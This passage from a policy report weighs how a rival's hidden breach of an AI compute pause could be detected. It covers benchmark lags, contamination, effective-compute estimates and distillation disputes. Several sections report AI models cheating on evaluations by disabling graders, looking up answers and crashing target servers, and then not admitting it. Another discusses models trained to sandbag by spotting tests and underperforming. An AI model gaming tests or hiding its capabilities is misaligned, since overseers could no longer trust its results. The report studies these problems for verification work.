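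CAISI's margin of error covers statistical noise but leaves out the much larger uncertainty about what to test. GPT-5.5 came out about eight months after GPT-5 and scored about 460 points higher, so American models were gaining roughly 55 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of ±28 points equals about two weeks of progress, whereas the choice of benchmarks shifted V4's lag by six months. CAISI also gives each domain equal weight, although V4's results in its two weakest domains, hacking and abstract reasoning, came from one benchmark each. An evaluator that counted all nine benchmarks equally would probably have rated V4 higher.

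Other estimates of the lag vary. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 have been only four months behind the best closed ones. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the lag of open models at four to seven months.

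Part of the variation comes from how analysts measure the lag. Scores jump between releases, so a rival's model rarely matches an earlier leading model exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that counting from the nearest leading model below the rival's score overstates the lag, while counting from the nearest one above understates it. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released in April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. It came out more than eight months after GPT-5, which scores 150.0, but only five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines and measure the distance between them, and CAISI also fits trend lines to its scores.

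Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a far smaller performance gap between the two countries and described it as "effectively closed". In March 2026, before V4 was released, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The American model, Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

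A percentage of such a score means very little, because the zero point is arbitrary. Calculated the same way, GPT-5.5's lead over V4 on CAISI's scale would be 57.5%. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut that lead to about 26% without any change in the models. If Arena points work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, which is a modest preference. Arena also measures which answers people like, and many everyday questions are too easy for a much stronger model to stand out. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that developers can tune their models to do well on Arena.

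The US and Chinese governments each have a preferred estimate of the gap between their countries' AI. In October the state-owned China Daily put it at around 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Under a pause their preferences might well reverse, since an accuser would want the rival's model to look strong and the accused would want it to look ordinary.

### Results that overstate capability

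Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. A developer may do this on purpose, but it can also happen by accident, since people discuss public benchmarks all over the web. Stanford HAI recounts that in 2025 critics said Meta might have trained its Llama 4 model on benchmark questions, which Meta disputed. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, its index would understate how far behind those models are.

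The usual sign of contamination is a model that does well on public tests and much worse on held-out ones. V4's results fit this pattern, but they don't prove contamination. V4 might be better at mathematics than at porting software, and developers can train a model on the general style of a benchmark without seeing its questions.

Developers can also raise a score by using more compute on each answer, either by letting the model reason for longer or by running it many times and keeping the best attempt. CAISI limits this by giving every model the same token budget. V4's score does not seem to come from unusually expensive answers, because at the developers' listed prices it cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar capability, on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI compared.

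The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows why it is important to count attempts. The two institutes had Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. A company that published only the successful attempt could truthfully announce that its model had taken over the network. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time.

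Models sometimes cheat on evaluations. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's old test records and found models looking up solutions on the internet and switching off the checks that graded their code. In at least 4.8% of the records from one internal hacking benchmark, the model succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. On the two public benchmarks they examined, the rates were 0.3% or lower.

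With some newer models, the problem is too large to correct. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tried to measure the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on the hours a skilled person would need. R&D World reported that the result was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A rival accused of breaking a pause could therefore cite the lowest figure to dispute a claim based on the highest.

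UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat in some of the institute's hacking tests. The models did not reliably admit it afterwards, so asking a model whether it cheated is not enough. The institute reads records of its tests by hand before it publishes a result. An accuser would need to show such records as well as a final score.

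### Results that understate capability

Testers may also fail to elicit a model's best performance. Elicitation means finding the right instructions, tools and settings, and small details can affect the scores. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 an instruction from Z.ai on how to lay out its answers to mathematics problems. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower.

Safeguards can lower a score too, because a model that refuses a hacking task fails it. American companies gave CAISI versions of their models with some safeguards switched off, and METR had a similar version of Sol. Chinese officials who tested the same models through a public service would get more refusals and could easily underrate the models. As a condition of METR's access, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

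A developer that had carried out a secret training run might deliberately make its model underperform. It could train the model to do badly on anything that resembled a test but use its full ability on customers' ordinary work. *Evasive Intelligence* compares AI agents to malware that behaves harmlessly when it detects that it is being analysed. An agent can often tell when it is in a test environment and change its behaviour. The article is about safety tests, but the same ability would help a developer hide a model's skills.

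Testers have more ways to uncover hidden capabilities if the model is open-weight. They can disguise tests as ordinary work, or train the model a little further on similar tasks and see whether its performance jumps. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it controls what the testers receive and could give them a weaker version. But it would have to prevent paying customers from noticing and reporting the difference.

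A high score on a held-out benchmark is hard to fake if the test has a fixed budget and records that others can check. A low score deserves less trust because it shows only how much the testers managed to get out of the model, which may be less than it can do.

### Demonstrations by models that outsiders cannot test

Companies also demonstrate models they have not released. Such a model has too few independent results for a CAISI score or an ECI, so outsiders can judge it only by what it produced.

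Competitions offer some protection against memorised answers because their problems are new. According to Stanford HAI, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. Experts can also check written solutions. But the time limit does not restrict how many chips a company uses, so it could have its model write thousands of solutions in parallel and submit the best. An observer could not tell this from the score alone.

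Research mathematics is harder to mark. Early in 2026, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, which allowed one week to solve ten unpublished problems from their own work. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that the company first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one.

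OpenAI removed most of that uncertainty on 1 August 2026, when it announced that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had solved ten problems that had defeated mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists for ten years or more. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes the 249-page manuscript and the accompanying proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can download the proofs and run the check. Readers still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, which takes expertise but far less work than checking a long proof by hand.

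Lean cannot establish that a result is new, so mathematicians who know the field have to judge that. OpenAI had been wrong about this before. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, called an earlier post by OpenAI's Kevin Weil "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. When OpenAI announced a new result in geometry in 2026, it published remarks from Bloom and two other mathematicians alongside it, according to CryptoRank.

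Even ten correct and new proofs leave much of Astra's ability unknown. OpenAI said that it had spent less than $2,000 on each problem at the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If Astra solved ten problems out of ten, the total cost was less than $20,000 and the model could probably solve many more. If it solved ten out of 1,000, the total could have approached $2 million and the success rate was 1%. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with both. The price also doesn't show how much compute was used to train Astra, since it covers only the use of the finished model.

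Outsiders also cannot see how much people helped the model. OpenAI published model-written accounts of the reasoning, but someone chose the problems and may have steered the work. Days earlier, Anthropic had described how its Claude Mythos Preview found weaknesses in cryptography, using $100,000 worth of tokens. Its staff had told the model more than once that they did not want "low hanging fruit". Results obtained with such steering are still real, but an accuser who credited them entirely to the model would overestimate what it can do.

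OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026), so outsiders could compare the demonstration with ordinary tests about a month later. The demonstration was genuine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics benchmark and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Scores that close to the maximum cannot show how much more the model can do. Because the older flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on flaws from the previous three months.

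On Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Astra has the highest ECI, at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Its lead comes from mathematics, where it set a record of 170. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A rival government that judged Astra by its ten proofs in August would have been right that it was exceptionally strong in mathematics, but wrong to assume it also led in programming.

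## Estimating hidden training compute from measured capability

A compute threshold limits training FLOP, not test scores, so an accuser that trusts its measurement of a rival's model still has to estimate how much compute was used to train it. An estimate based on the accuser's own training methods will be too high if the rival's are better, and methods improve quickly.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine the amount of compute and the quality of the methods in a single quantity, effective compute:

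E = A × C

C is the training compute, and A is an efficiency factor. A developer using a fixed reference method would need A times as much compute to reach the same capability, so A = 1 for the reference method itself. Anson Ho, who explains the idea in a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, counts both better algorithms and better training data towards A.

Testing a model reveals at most E. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a rival's new model is as good as one that took the accuser 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The rival could have used the accuser's methods in a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It could also have found methods twice as efficient and broken the limit with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or found methods ten times as efficient and stayed within the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. E is 10²⁵ FLOP in all three cases, so the test scores would be the same.

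The accuser can, however, calculate the efficiency gain the rival would have needed to stay legal. This is the compute used to train the accuser's model divided by the threshold, or ten in this example. The accusation then depends on whether a tenfold gain was plausible in the time available.

In the study behind Epoch AI's capability index, Ho and colleagues express the link between capability and compute as a formula:

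capability = k × ln(C) + b

A model's capability can be related to its training compute C by the equation capability = k ln(C) + b, where k is how strongly capability rises with compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. k is estimated at about 0.168, on a scale where GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. (Epoch AI's published index uses larger numbers.) Solving for C gives exp((capability − b) / k), so an accuser that misjudges the capability or b by 0.1, about a tenth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, gets the compute wrong by a factor of 1.8.

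### Published estimates of software progress

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. They collected hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted this formula to them:

L = L₀ + u / (q_N × N)^α + v / (q_D × D)^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and L₀ is the part that no model can avoid. N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and u, v, α and β are constants. The factors q_N and q_D represent software. When q_D = 2, a model learns as much from each token as it would have learned from two with older software. The study assumed that both factors grow at a steady rate and estimated the rates that best fit the data. The estimates imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3× a year, or about 22,000×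 over the whole period.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that this method assumes every laboratory in a given year has the same software. Developers decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work, so the formula may attribute the effects of software to data, or the reverse. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 study got about 0.04. Because the estimated logarithmic growth rate is divided by β, Whitfill's first rough correction makes it about nine times smaller, which would reduce 2.8× a year to about 1.1×. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and that the error can also go the other way. In a simulation where software really improved by 45% a year, the method estimated 16.5% if better software tended to go with more data and 93% if it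 tended to go with less.

Experiments avoid this problem, because the researcher decides which model gets which method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models of two designs, the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the LSTM, which it replaced from 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they estimated was about the size of a leading training run in 2023, and added other known improvements. This gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360× since 2012, or about 2.1× a year. An earlier version of the paper gave 2.23× a year at 10²³ FLOP, according to Ho.

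The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that with a 25% error in the difference between the two curves' slopes, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year over the same eleven years. Their experiments also left out improvements in data and nearly everything developers do in post-training.

Ho and colleagues used capability scores instead of loss, so their estimate includes some post-training. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes of each generation in the same way. They then held k fixed and calculated b for other models. Among the most capable ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6×. The estimate of k uses only twelve models, and the result is sensitive to which ones are included. Llama 2 alone gives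 4× a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×.

The highest figures come from Aaron Scher, first author of the draft treaty with the 10²⁴ limit. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once some model already has it. For each capability level, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by 16× a year on the median line and by about 60× on a weighted average of the lines. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a pace of about 40× a year.

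Ho reviewed all this work in 2026 and guessed that software progress, including post-training, is about 10× a year, but said the guess might change from day to day. Part of the evidence for a rate of several times a year is that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as its earlier GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

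| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Range given | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | Hundreds of models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | 25 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× (from their sensitivity test) | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability scores and compute of leading models | 6× | 1× to 50× | 15 months |
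| MIRI (Scher's forecast) | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) | 9 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 12 months |

The last column assumes that progress continues at the central rate. The estimates differ enough to matter in a dispute. A lawful developer needs about three years on the slowest estimate to do what Scher would expect in nine months.

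*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) noted that in October 2026 researchers still disagreed by an order of magnitude about how fast AI efficiency was improving. It pooled three estimates for training models with one for running them and got about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies count different things. The 2024 study stops before reasoning models such as o1 and R1. Ho cites an estimate that the first of these gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as ten times more training compute would have produced. Any estimate that covers 2024 and 2025 includes at least part of that gain. Estimates also rise if they include distilled models, since researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, not the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from.

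Estimates of catch-up progress depend heavily on which model reached a capability level first. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a compute-heavy approach, not because training methods had been transformed in a week. Even so, the trend line for the compute needed to reach that level fell by almost 30,000× a year. Ho gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the compute. If compute requirements kept falling fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year.

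Scher answered this objection by repeating the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that many people consider inefficient. The weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. So those two models do not explain the high result, although they show how badly a single pair of models can mislead. An accuser usually has only one pair to compare, the suspicious model and the one it resembles.

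Estimates of software progress also depend on the level of performance chosen as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the image-recognition predecessor to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, re-examined a well-known estimate and found that it varied about tenfold between easy and hard targets. As compute grows, even old methods soon reach an easy target, so software seems to contribute little, while at a hard target nearly all the improvement looks like software. An accuser could therefore make lawful progress look slow by citing a rate for an easy target, and the accused could make it look fast by citing one for a hard target.

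### Whether these rates would hold during a pause

All of these rates come from a period when developers kept using more compute. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A pause would stop that growth, and some software progress might stop with it.

Gundlach and colleagues give the main reason to expect this. On their fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A company that invented nothing and only trained larger Transformers each year would therefore seem to grow more efficient. They put this apparent progress at about 63% a year if the LSTM is the reference method, and at zero if the reference is an ordinary modern Transformer. In their reconstruction, the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and training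 data account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both help less at smaller scales, and at 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain since 2012 might be only about 20×.

Developers held at a fixed threshold could get such gains only once. New ones would also be harder to find, because a method that works well at large scale can show little benefit in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow software progress. If they are right, an accuser that assumed pre-pause rates of software progress would overestimate what lawful developers could achieve, and could mistake a real breach for lawful progress.

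Better data is the main reason to doubt these estimates. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, describes a small-scale experiment with older and newer model designs and text collections. The simplest reading of the results is that most pre-training progress from 2019 to 2024 came from the text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by a writer who disclaims any expertise in training language models, reaches a similar view from the published literature. It estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, produced perhaps a 10× improvement in total, or about 30% a year. It attributes much of the remaining progress to data, including data that stronger models write for weaker ones.

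Developers can select or write better data without larger training runs, so this part of software progress could continue under a pause. Ho also points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale do.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as only weak evidence against extrapolating from past rates, and as somewhat stronger evidence that limiting research would fail if compute kept growing. Barnett thinks governments would need to place some restrictions on research, as well as limit compute, to hold AI back for more than a few months.

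Figures for total progress can overstate how fast lawful models would improve during a pause. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of effective compute at about 10× a year. Unlike Ho's similar-sounding estimate, this figure includes better chips and larger purchases of them, which could not increase the compute in a lawful run already at the limit. Ho and colleagues estimate the contribution of software separately. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year on their scale, and software alone would have brought about 0.3, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. If software progress continued at the same rate during a pause, lawful models would still improve at roughly half the old speed.

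### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Some evidence suggests that the capability of the best models indicates how much compute was used to train them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models on a broad knowledge and reasoning test with each model's training compute, release date and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. For the top performers, compute accounted for roughly 80–90% of the score. An accuser could cite this to argue that no developer can build a leading model without a very large training run.

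The top performer at the end of their data was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-5 came out just over five months after it, was clearly better, and probably took less compute to train. Earlier models in the series had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, as the AI news site Transformer noted in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

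Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this could happen. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they learned to train models to reason, and post-training became far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount as before on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and it faced competitive pressure to release a model soon.

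An accuser using the formula from Ho and colleagues would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's training compute. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on their capability scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If methods had stayed the same, the difference of 0.56 would have required exp(0.56 / 0.168), or about 28 times as much compute. Software progress of 10× a year reduces this to about 10 times. Even at 200× a year, the top of Scher's range, the accuser would have concluded that OpenAI used almost three times as much compute for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.5.

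If the threshold had been set at GPT-4.5's compute, that accusation would have been false. The calculation is slightly biased against the accuser, because GPT-5's score comes from its highest reasoning setting, which uses much more compute on each answer. GPT-4.5 was also an inefficient reference model. Mertens and colleagues found that it did worse than its compute, release date and developer would predict. But an accuser would seldom know that its reference model was inefficient until someone had built a better one.

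This comparison covers only the final training runs, and Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates. OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A threshold for single runs would not include the compute used for experiments. Under an agreement that limited a company's total research compute, GPT-5 might have counted as the larger project.

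### An illustration: how likely is a lawful gain?

Suppose a rival releases a model exactly one year after a reference model of equal capability, and the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP. If the reference model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the rival needed a tenfold gain in efficiency to stay within the threshold. The required gain rises to 30-fold if the reference model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and to 100-fold if it took 10²⁶ FLOP.

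To turn a forecast of software progress into a probability, one can assume that the year's gain follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Ho's 80% interval from 2× to 50× then fixes the curve. The median is √(2 × 50) = 10, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(50 / 2) / 2.56, or about 1.26. The probability of a gain of at least G is

P = 1 − Φ(ln(G / 10) / 1.26)

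where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Scher's interval gives a median of 20 and a standard deviation of about 1.80.

| Gain needed to stay legal | Chance on Ho's interval | Chance on Scher's interval (MIRI) |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 50% | 65% |
| 30× | 19% | 41% |
| 100× | 3% | 18.5% |

Both forecasts make a tenfold gain from software progress at least as likely as not, so the choice between them hardly matters for a gain of that size. It matters much more for a hundredfold gain, where the chance that software progress could explain the model is about one in thirty if an accuser relies on Ho and almost one in five if a defender relies on Scher. These figures are the chances that a large enough gain was available to a lawful developer, not the chances that the rival complied.

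The accusation also weakens quickly as the reference model ages. If the rival's model appears two years after the reference model, a hundredfold gain requires only 10× a year. Under Ho's interval, assuming the same rate in both years, the chance of such a gain rises from 3% to 50%. An accuser therefore needs to know when the rival trained its model and how old the reference model is.

The fitted curves describe uncertainty about the general rate of progress but leave out the differences between developers, which are large. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, mainly with smaller models. Even within one company, after adjusting for release dates, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were about 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, the gap was 186×.

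If we add this variation to the illustration by treating the 41× as the width of a second, independent bell curve, the chance of a hundredfold gain on Ho's interval rises from 3% to about 11%. This probably overstates the chance, because some of the 41× comes from models that specialise in subjects the test doesn't cover. But leaving the variation out would understate it, because the accuser is judging one particular model from one company.

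Uncertainty about the reference model would widen the range again. The accuser knows the model's training compute exactly if it trained the model, but may have only an estimate if a third company did. A wasteful reference model, such as Grok 3, makes the required gain look harder than it was, and an unusually efficient one makes it look easier. Software progress might also slow during a pause, which would reduce all the probabilities in the table by an amount nobody has measured.

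### Matching a known model and exceeding every known model

Large efficiency gains are easiest to achieve when a rival is only matching a capability that another model already has. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, may have learned how the leader reached it, and can use existing models to produce training data. DeepSeek was in this position with R1, which matched o1 some months after OpenAI had shown what a reasoning model could do. Ho remarks that DeepSeek's success is less mysterious if software improves severalfold each year.

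A model more capable than any known model is harder to explain without a breach of the pause. Ho notes that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but does not by itself let the developer exceed it. To go further, the developer needs new methods, better data or more compute. Results from Mertens and colleagues suggest that leading developers have usually needed more compute, though GPT-5 was an exception.

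How strongly a record-breaking model suggests a violation depends on where the agreement sets the compute threshold. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025. Under a limit of 10²⁴, a developer training a model from scratch would need training methods about 100 times more efficient to match a run of that size. That would take two years if efficiency improved 10× a year, or about six years at 2.1× a year. A record-breaking model in the first months of such a pause would be very suspicious. But if the agreement froze training compute at the level of the largest existing runs, the first lawful improvement in software could set a new record, so a record would be weak evidence of a violation.

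If the rival's model is more capable than any model with known training compute, the accuser has to extrapolate. Suppose it is 0.3 units above the best model with known compute on the scale used by Ho and colleagues. The value of k from Llama 2 implies that the rival's model used 4.5 times the compute of that model, while the value from Llama 3.1 implies 12 times. An accuser could choose either figure without any evidence about the rival.

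A sudden speedup in AI progress is also an unclear sign of hidden training. Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data whether their method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress. It usually did so within two or three months, but when the pace hadn't changed, it still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. In the real data, they found that the best models began improving almost twice as fast in about April 2024, when no pause was in effect.

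## How a rival could improve its models without a forbidden training run

A developer that respects a compute threshold can still release better models. It can train on a stronger model's outputs, continue training an existing model, use more compute for each answer, build better software around the model, or release something it trained before the pause began. An accuser needs to know how much each route can add and what evidence would rule it out. The accuser should also avoid counting gains twice, since estimates of software progress that cover data and post-training, such as Ho's 10× a year, already include part of these gains.

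### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the developer sends the teacher many tasks, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. This gives the student worked solutions that it would otherwise have had to find by trial and error. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write new practice tasks. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the technique as widespread in the post-training of that year's leading models.

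DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, is a standard example of the gain. Epoch AI notes that it kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training compute. The implied saving of more than thirtyfold is generous, because the last few points on a test usually take the most compute. A developer training from scratch could probably also have reached 97% of BERT's level with much less compute than BERT used. DistilBERT also started from some of BERT's parameters, whereas a company that distils a foreign model over the internet gets only text.

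Even so, the student's side of the work can be very cheap. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If each example ran to 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take

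6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (10,750 × 10,000) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Training the student model on answers from OpenAI's model took about one two-thousandth of the compute that the Scher draft treaty allows for post-training. A threshold on the student's training run would not count the compute OpenAI had already used to make those answers valuable.

### The allegations of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. Such traffic would show that someone collected the outputs, but not how much R1 learned from them. DeepSeek denied having used OpenAI's outputs intentionally,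 and the later replications suggested that its method could work without them.

Anthropic published numbers a year later. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The company traced them through internet addresses, account data and, in DeepSeek's case, details that pointed to specific researchers. It updated the figures in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and added more companies:

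| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
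| MiniMax | 13 million | no new count | |

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, so the 12.1 million exchanges in July cannot have contributed to it. Only the 150,000 from February could have, along with any that Anthropic missed or that DeepSeek took from other companies. At 10,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. They could have helped teach V4 particular skills, but they could not have replaced its pre-training.

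The MiniMax case is better evidence of dependence, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax probably would not have done this if it considered the data marginal.

Still, exchange counts measure effort, and nobody has published a measurement of how much the distillation improved these models. Anthropic writes that distillation in its own research gave significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Anthropic also has a stake in how large the gains appear, because it competes with the accused companies and supports export controls. In February it argued that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as a sign that the controls don't work.

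American agencies went further than Anthropic. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that listed the American models each of six Chinese companies had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was "not a supplement" to the companies' development "but the critical core of it", as KEYT quoted them. That conclusion doesn't follow, because answers from a stronger model are cheap to collect, so a company might collect millions of them for a modest gain.

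Chinese officials have called the charges groundless while also defending distillation. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry described it as a normal technical and commercial issue that Washington was politicising. AsiaOne reported that in private talks in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no commitments. An American official familiar with those talks called industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries' models had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

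The advisory accused DeepSeek of distilling American models to make R1, and Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports the agencies' view that this made DeepSeek's claim of using very little computing power false. But DeepSeek's chip-hours could be accurate and simply leave out the computing power OpenAI had used to train the model being copied. Under a pause, a Chinese developer accused of a secret training run could cite the American advisory to argue that its gains came from distillation, and Washington would have to argue that distillation had contributed less than its own agencies had said.

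### The delays of November 2026

In autumn 2026 American companies made distillation harder, which provided a rough test of how much Chinese developers depended on it. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German article that draws on Reuters and The Information, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic stepped up their countermeasures from September, giving suspicious requests worse answers or passing them to weaker models.

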